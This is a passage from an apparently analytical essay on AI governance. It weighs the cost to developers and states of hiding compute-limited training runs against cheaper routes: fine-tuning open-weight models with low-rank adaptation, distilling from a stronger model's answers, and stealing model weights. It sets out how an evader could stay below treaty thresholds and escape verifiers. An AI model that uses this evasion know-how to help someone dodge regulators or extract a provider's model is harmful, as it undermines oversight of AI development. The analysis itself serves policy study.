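
E + P × (F + L) < C + D + r × G

where D is the cost of delay and r the chance of refusal. If r and D are zero, this is the rule for a reporting duty. If r is 1 and there is nothing to apply for, it is the rule for a ban. A licensing office can therefore discourage evasion by deciding quickly and refusing rarely, as well as by searching for hidden runs.

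Scher and colleagues would require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which is a licensing system of this kind. These runs are the easiest to hide, because a single unregistered site can complete all but the largest of them within two years.

Suppose a developer expects a model in this range to be worth $10 million more than it costs to train. The chips for one hidden site cost an extra $400,000, the chance of detection is 1%, and the penalty is $100 million. Hiding has an expected cost of about $1.5 million. Even if applying for approval is free and instant, the developer does better by hiding once the chance of refusal exceeds about 15%. Regulators who want to be strict about approvals in this range would need a much better way to find training sites that fit in a single room.

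If a model must pass a review before release, hiding the training run doesn't help a developer that wants to sell it, because the model still has to pass the review. Secrecy helps only a developer that plans to use the model privately, and a rule about releases may not cover private use. But a refusal after training costs the developer more than one before it, because the developer has already paid for the run.

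CSIS reports that the White House considered a mandatory review in 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities. The executive order that followed in June created only a voluntary scheme. Illinois made outside evaluation compulsory in SB 315, whereas California and New York left it optional. Outside evaluation makes it harder for a developer to make false claims about a declared model, but the evaluator won't know about a model that nobody has declared.

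### An agreed slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies coordinate the pace of progress and that governments cooperate globally. Later that month, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and that Washington had announced a channel for AI incidents. A binding slowdown would give developers a reason to hide training runs, but a dialogue does not, because it doesn't limit anyone's training.

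Under a slowdown, a developer that obeys still gets its model, but later, so cheating gains only a head start. A slow, scattered run is therefore a poor way to cheat. Suppose an agreement delays training models of a certain size by one year, and lawful developers then need three months to train one. They finish after 15 months, while an evader who starts a two-year hidden run on the first day finishes nine months after them.

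To finish in six months and gain a nine-month lead, the evader would need about 625 sites and $441 million of hardware, before any premium. A company would rarely find that worthwhile. A state might if it could use one large secret data centre, which would avoid most of the losses from spreading training across many sites. A slowdown lasting many years gives a patient evader time to get ahead, and the incentives to evade it are close to those under a ban.

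A weaker agreement, discussed in War on the Rocks, would let both countries continue as long as they warned each other of large runs. Operators would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint technical body would compare them with chip inventories.

Governments would find even this reporting duty burdensome, because the records could show how fast a country can mobilise its computing and which facilities serve its military. C for a state may therefore be far above the €1 million that a company spends on tests and documents. War on the Rocks argues that mutual warning is plausible only if both sides expect development to continue, neither expects a small lead to bring a lasting monopoly, and the harm from a sudden emergency race would outweigh the benefit of secrecy. A government that expects its lead to be decisive has little reason to give warning.

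### Companies, start-ups and states

A large listed company has the weakest case for hiding a run. It earns money by selling its models, and any fine under the European law would be proportional to its turnover. Hiding a run would save it very little under today's reporting duties. Under a ban, it could use a secret model for its own research or software, but only a few people could know where the results came from.

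A start-up has less to lose from a fine. If it owns $20 million of assets, a $100 million penalty is in effect a $20 million one, and at a 29% chance of detection the break-even value of the 10^25 FLOP model falls from $104 million to about $72 million. Criminal charges against its managers would deter it more than a larger fine. The cost of training limits most start-ups more than penalties do. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about a draft of the bill, puts the cost of an open run at the Californian threshold in the high tens of millions of dollars, too much for an early-stage company. A run at the treaty draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP is far cheaper, so a global ban at that limit would have to deter many more start-ups than SB 53 does.

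Neither the hardware bill nor a fine matters much to a state, so its main penalty is how other countries respond. If a government valued a secret model at $10 billion and faced a 29% chance of detection, the response would have to cost it at least $24 billion to make evasion unprofitable. At a 3% chance, the figure is over $300 billion. Sanctions on that scale are possible against some countries but hard to imagine against the United States or China, which would lead the treaty. Better detection is therefore more useful against a powerful state than the threat of harsher punishment, provided other governments respond at all.

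### Whether strict rules provoke evasion

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 newsletter essay, warns that attempts to control AI could lead to something like the war on drugs, with governments "driving much of AI development into the dark". It also points out that an evader can use a threshold to work out how small to make each part of a run. The essay argues that governments should build institutions that can cope with widespread AI rather than try to restrict its development.

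The decision rule supports part of this argument, because replacing a reporting duty with a ban can raise the benefit of hiding a 10^25 FLOP run from about $1 million to over $100 million. Rahman, who favours stronger controls, also expects the motive to grow. Rahman considers scattered training "economically unpalatable" today because of its extra cost, but thinks developers might pay that cost if regulation began to hold them back. Hyperdimensional likewise doubts that leading companies would hide their training under current market conditions.

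Scher and colleagues would answer that a strict limit can be combined with measures that make detection more likely. Their treaty combines the ban with a search for existing chips, tracking of new ones, monitoring of how owners use them, inspections, whistleblower protection and sanctions. Governments would be unlikely to accept such intrusive monitoring just to check whether companies had filed safety documents.

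A ban also makes evidence easier to interpret. Under a reporting law, an inspector who finds a large training run must still check whether the developer declared it, whereas under the treaty draft any new run above 10^24 FLOP is a violation. Inspectors would still have to distinguish training from the use of existing models, which the draft allows.

The comparison with drugs fits low training limits better than high ones. Small producers can make many drugs from ordinary materials, while nearly all advanced AI chips come from a few factories. A ban on frontier-scale training therefore looks enforceable, because an evader would need so many chips. Scher and colleagues set their limit low, at 10^24 FLOP, because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. But many more organisations could afford to break a ban at that level, so enforcing it would be more like enforcing a ban on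 drugs.

I find the case for strict limits convincing only if monitoring comes first. A ban without a reliable count of chips would give developers a motive to hide while leaving the chance of detection low. American export controls came close to this, and large-scale smuggling into China followed.

Registering chips while large training runs are still lawful would avoid some of this problem. Developers would have little reason to spend $35 million hiding hardware they could use openly, so a later ban would start with a fairly complete register. Scher and colleagues propose introducing their agreement in stages, which would allow registration to come before a ban. The first count would still be the weak point, because anyone who saw the ban coming could hold chips back before the strongest inspections began.

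## Cheaper routes to a capable model

A developer can get a capable model without training one from scratch. It can download a published model and train it further, train its own model on a stronger model's answers, or steal a finished model. The first two usually cost far less than the $31 million of hardware in the 34-site run, and all three can produce a better model than that run would.

### Training a published model further

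Anyone who downloads an open-weight model benefits from all the compute used to train it. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Rahman's 34-site run delivers 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP after the adjustment for overtraining. An evader would therefore have to train covertly for two years to roughly match the training compute of a model it could have downloaded at the start. The two-site run, at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would fall well short.

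K2.5 is a strong model, although equal compute doesn't guarantee equal ability. It scores 148 on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 150 for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 126 for GPT-4, which took more than three times as much compute as K2.5.

The four-month lag of open models on that index is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag may be longer for hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai), did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older.

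AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because the test covered few networks. It also warns that open models may not repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks for Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Half a year seems a fair working estimate of the lag in this field.

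Further training can cost almost nothing or several million dollars, depending on what the developer wants to add. The table compares three published cases with the treaty draft's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. The costs assume $2 per chip-hour.

| Model | Further training | FLOP | Rental cost | Multiple of the treaty draft's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 (2025) | 1,000 worked solutions | about 10^19 | under $20 | 0.0001 |
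| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-V3 | 2 to 6 × 10^23 | $294,000 | 2 to 6 |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 15 trillion more tokens on Kimi K2 | 2.9 × 10^24 | about $5 million | 29 |

Academic researchers made s1 from an open model with 32 billion parameters. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the largest group of chips that the treaty draft leaves unregistered. The model's score on a difficult mathematics exam rose from 27% to 50%. The gain was narrow, however, and the researchers had picked their 1,000 training examples from a pool of 59,000.

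DeepSeek reported that turning its V3 model into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours. At the speed of the original V3 run, that comes to about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's totals imply about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, partly because they refer to a later version of R1. Reinforcement learning tends to keep chips less busy than pretraining, so even the lower figure may be too high. The treaty draft's limit is close to the compute used to turn V3 into one of the best-known reasoning models, so a slightly more efficient copy of the R1 recipe might be legal.

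The K2.5 figure comes from the usual formula, 6 × parameters × training tokens, which gives 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion because the model uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token. About half of the model's total compute therefore went to further training. The limit would clearly prohibit a second round of pretraining on that scale.

Memory is less of an obstacle than it is for a hidden pretraining run. Adjusting every parameter of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take five of Rahman's larger sites. But a developer can leave the original parameters alone and train small additions to them, a method called low-rank adaptation. For a layer with a weight matrix W, the new layer is

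W(new) = W + B × A

where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W has 10,000 rows and columns, it holds 100 million numbers. With 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A, the two matrices together hold 320,000. The frozen model needs only about one byte per parameter, or 671 GB for V3, which fits in a room with 16 H100s. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab reported in 2025 that such additions match full retraining in reinforcement learning and on modest amounts of data, but fall behind on large datasets.

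This route leaves very little for a verifier to find. Downloading the model is legal, and the developer doesn't need to buy anything unusual. European law barely covers it either, because under the Commission's 2025 guidelines someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if doing so takes more than a third of the original training compute. The chips in a single unregistered room would take about seven months to pass the treaty draft's limit at DeepSeek's training speed, or ten weeks at full speed, and the verifier would have to find the room first.

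The route would close only if developers stopped publishing their models, and then only for future models, because, as AISI points out, a developer can't withdraw a model or restore its safeguards once others have copies. Developers may also publish less without any law requiring it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American developer of the Claude models, says that Chinese companies seem to be keeping their best models to themselves. Epoch AI's data partly fit this claim. Alibaba offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only as an online service, but Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 a few weeks later.

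### Training on a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, to produce the same answers. If the student can see only the teacher's text, training minimises

loss = −Σ log p(next token of the teacher's answer | question and answer so far)

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher wrote. This is ordinary training, except that a better model has written the text.

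In 2025, DeepSeek used its own R1 as the teacher for an open model with 32 billion parameters, which it trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning examples from R1. On the same mathematics exam as before, the student scored 72.6% and R1 scored 79.8%. The 32-billion-parameter model scored only 47% when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. For the small model, copying R1 thus took less compute and produced better results than reinforcement learning.

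If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take less than 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which monitoring would begin under the treaty draft. That much text would cost about $200,000 at $50 per million tokens, the price that Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives for Anthropic's Fable model.

Mathematics may be the easiest case, because a long worked solution contains most of what a student model has to learn. Gudibande and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that student models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but gained little on tasks that the examples didn't cover. An April 2026 cable from the US State Department, quoted in The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, says that models distilled without permission seem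 comparable on selected benchmarks but "do not replicate the full performance of the original system". This agrees with the paper's finding, although the cable is a diplomatic document and not a measurement.

### The campaigns of 2026

American companies say that Chinese developers have distilled their models on a very large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee in a memo that DeepSeek was still copying its models. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reports that the memo suggested OpenAI's attempts to block the practice had not ended it.

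Anthropic's figures were much larger by September. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists the main ones:

| Company | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | June and July |

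These numbers don't measure how much the companies' models gained. According to Infobae, Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, so part of the traffic may have served customers rather than training. The counts can also change a good deal. Tom's Hardware describes an earlier letter to senators in which Anthropic put Alibaba's campaign at 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter export controls, so its claims need outside confirmation. The American government has provided some. Exame reports that the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cyber security agency CISA named six Chinese companies in an alert two days before Anthropic's report.

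The sharpest dispute is over Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot released in July. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to create it. According to The Information's *Nvidia Shares Are Priced For Everything To Go Wrong*, the Bureau of Industry and Security is formally investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies have had access to advanced American chips. The bureau could put Moonshot on the Entity List, which would restrict its access to American technology.

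Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations and said that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who pointed to the lack of published evidence. Their objection is reasonable, because records of questions sent to Fable would not prove that the answers explain K3's performance.

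Whatever K3's origins, a joint British and American evaluation placed its hacking skills significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

Better evidence that distillation matters came in the autumn, when it became harder. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, says that Zhipu missed its November date for GLM-5.5 partly because safeguards against distillation had improved, though this claim comes from one anonymous source. The new chip rule threatened further delay. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that losing access to a teacher model slows the later training phases and the smaller releases between flagships, while losing computing power delays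 the flagships themselves.

### How exposed a distiller is

Distillation requires regularly querying another company's model, and that company has strong reason to look for it. Anthropic says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. For a developer that has to keep its whole project secret, distillation would leave records on someone else's servers, unlike training in a hidden server room.

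The known consequences have been mild so far. Malay Mail (2026) reports that a US interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, but the government still hadn't published the listing in June 2026. A company that expects to lose only some accounts can tolerate a higher chance of detection than an evader under a treaty, if discovery would lead inspectors to the evader's chips.

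Providers can keep developers from copying their models by checking customers, watching for large coordinated campaigns and making the models' answers less useful for training. Governments can also restrict access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a 12 June order that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models.

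A distiller that is blocked from one model can switch to another. Infobae reports that Zhipu gave up on Fable because its defences were too good and turned to an older Claude model. According to *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026), Moonshot began using models from Google and Meta. Protection at one company therefore pushes a distiller towards the best model that is still poorly protected. In the worst case that is an open-weight model, which the distiller can query on its own machines without anyone noticing.

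The treaty draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would hardly matter here. That is enough to train a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token on about 520 billion tokens. Even the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would fit within that if they averaged less than 3,400 tokens each.

### Stealing a finished model

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of the model's abilities. A model with a trillion parameters is about 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter, so it fits on a portable drive. It also fits in the memory of 16 H100s, so it could be run from a single unregistered room.

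The main public study of model weight theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They identified 38 ways of attacking a developer and sorted attackers into five classes by the resources available for a single operation.

| Attacker | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 1 | days | $1,000 |
| Skilled professional | 1 | weeks | $10,000 |
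| Criminal group or insider | 10 | months | $1 million |
| Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 | a year | $10 million |
| Most capable states, top priority | 1,000 | years | $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues then defined five security levels, each likely to stop the corresponding class of attacker and all weaker ones. They judged that no developer could yet reach the fifth level and that doing so would take years and help from government security agencies. A start-up trying to avoid a compute threshold belongs near the top of this table, among the attackers that good commercial security should stop. A major power belongs at the bottom, and the study gives little reason to think a developer could keep it out.

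The study describes possible attacks, and there is much less evidence of actual ones. Two leaks are well documented. Meta shared its first Llama model with selected researchers in early 2023, and a copy was online within about a week. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. In both cases the people responsible probably had legitimate access, and neither model was the best of its time. As of late 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights.

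That record is only mildly reassuring. A state that stole a model for its own use would have no reason to announce it, and the developer might never notice, because copying a model leaves the original in place. But an evader can't count on going unnoticed. If the developer does find out, the thief faces criminal charges or a diplomatic crisis, and the verifier learns that somebody has a model to hide.

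Stronger security is the only direct remedy, which means keeping copies of the model in few places, limiting how many people can access them and controlling how much data can leave the building. A treaty that concentrated chips in declared facilities would make some of this easier, but every intelligence agency would also know where the best models are.

### The routes compared

The first row of the table is Rahman's 34-site run at a 50% price premium. The costs of the other routes exclude staff and the chips needed to use the model afterwards.

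| Route | Cost | Capability | Exposure | What would close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden training, 10^25 FLOP | $45 million and two years | About the compute of Kimi K2.5 | 34 sites, suppliers and staff | Chip register, inspections, informers |
| Further training of an open model | Under $20 to about $5 million | About 4 months behind the frontier, 4 to 7 on cyber tasks; can be better at one skill | Very low | An end to publication, for future models only |
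| Distillation | Roughly $200,000 to $10 million | Close to the teacher on skills the examples cover, weaker elsewhere | High towards the provider, low towards a chip inspector | Customer checks and detection at every provider |
| Stolen weights | Up to $10 million for a routine state operation, up to $1 billion for a top priority | Equal to the stolen model | Severe if noticed | Security that no developer had reached in 2024 |

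Distillation ranges in scale from 800,000 long answers to the Alibaba campaign. At 1,000 tokens per exchange and $50 per million tokens, 151 million exchanges would cost about $7.5 million.

For a company that wants a good model and doesn't care who made it, the option in the first row is the worst choice. A hidden model adds almost nothing when the company can download a model of about the same quality for free, so a $45 million training run can't pay for itself.

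### Why someone might still train in secret

Every substitute for covert training depends on a stronger model that somebody else has built, so a rational evader might still train a model covertly. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge and colleagues find that distillation can beat ordinary training when a teacher already exists, but that a developer who would have to train a teacher for just one student generally does better to train the student directly.

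A developer that only copies a model can't surpass it. By adding training of its own, the developer can surpass the original at a particular skill, as the s1 project's gains in mathematics suggest. Surpassing it at all skills takes the kind of large training run that copying was meant to avoid.

The behaviour of Chinese companies supports the view that copying cannot fully replace training. They can download each other's models, and American officials accuse them of distilling the best closed ones, yet they still compete for scarce chips to pretrain new models. Zhipu designed GLM-5.5 with about 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing, according to The Business Times. If copying were enough, losing those chips would cause little delay. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its policy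 paper, estimating that closing off both distillation and the gaps in chip controls could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months.

A government that wants a lead over its rivals therefore still has a reason to train in secret, but it would need a large hidden data centre or chips diverted on a national scale. Rahman's small sites can't train a model beyond today's frontier, however many of them the government buys.

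A ban changes the comparison slowly. Scher and colleagues want to keep current AI applications available, so people could still query the strongest existing models, and the weights would still be stored somewhere. Open models with several times the banned amount of training would remain on thousands of private computers. Copying would therefore be as attractive on the day the treaty took effect as it was before. After that, there would be no new, better models to copy, and the four-month lag would disappear because open models could catch up once the frontier stopped advancing.

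Better training methods would then gradually favour new runs over old files. Suppose an existing model took m times as much compute as the evader can muster, and methods improve by a factor of g a year. A new hidden run would match the old model after

t = ln(m) ÷ ln(g)

years. If m is 10, that takes 5.7 years at Rahman's guess of 1.5-fold progress under the treaty, and 2.1 years at threefold progress. The estimate is somewhat short, because the owner of the old model can use some of the new methods to improve it.

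In the early years of a ban, the most attractive way to violate it is probably to download a strong open model and give it more reinforcement learning than the law allows. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining, and it builds on compute that somebody else has paid for. With a few rooms of chips, an evader starting from a model like K2.5 could go beyond anything published in at least one field.

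The treaty draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training is meant to block this route. The limit matters more than its size suggests, but it is also the hardest to enforce. The verifier would be looking for sites that are legal to own and may need to run for less than a year, and the finished model would look much like the publicly available one.
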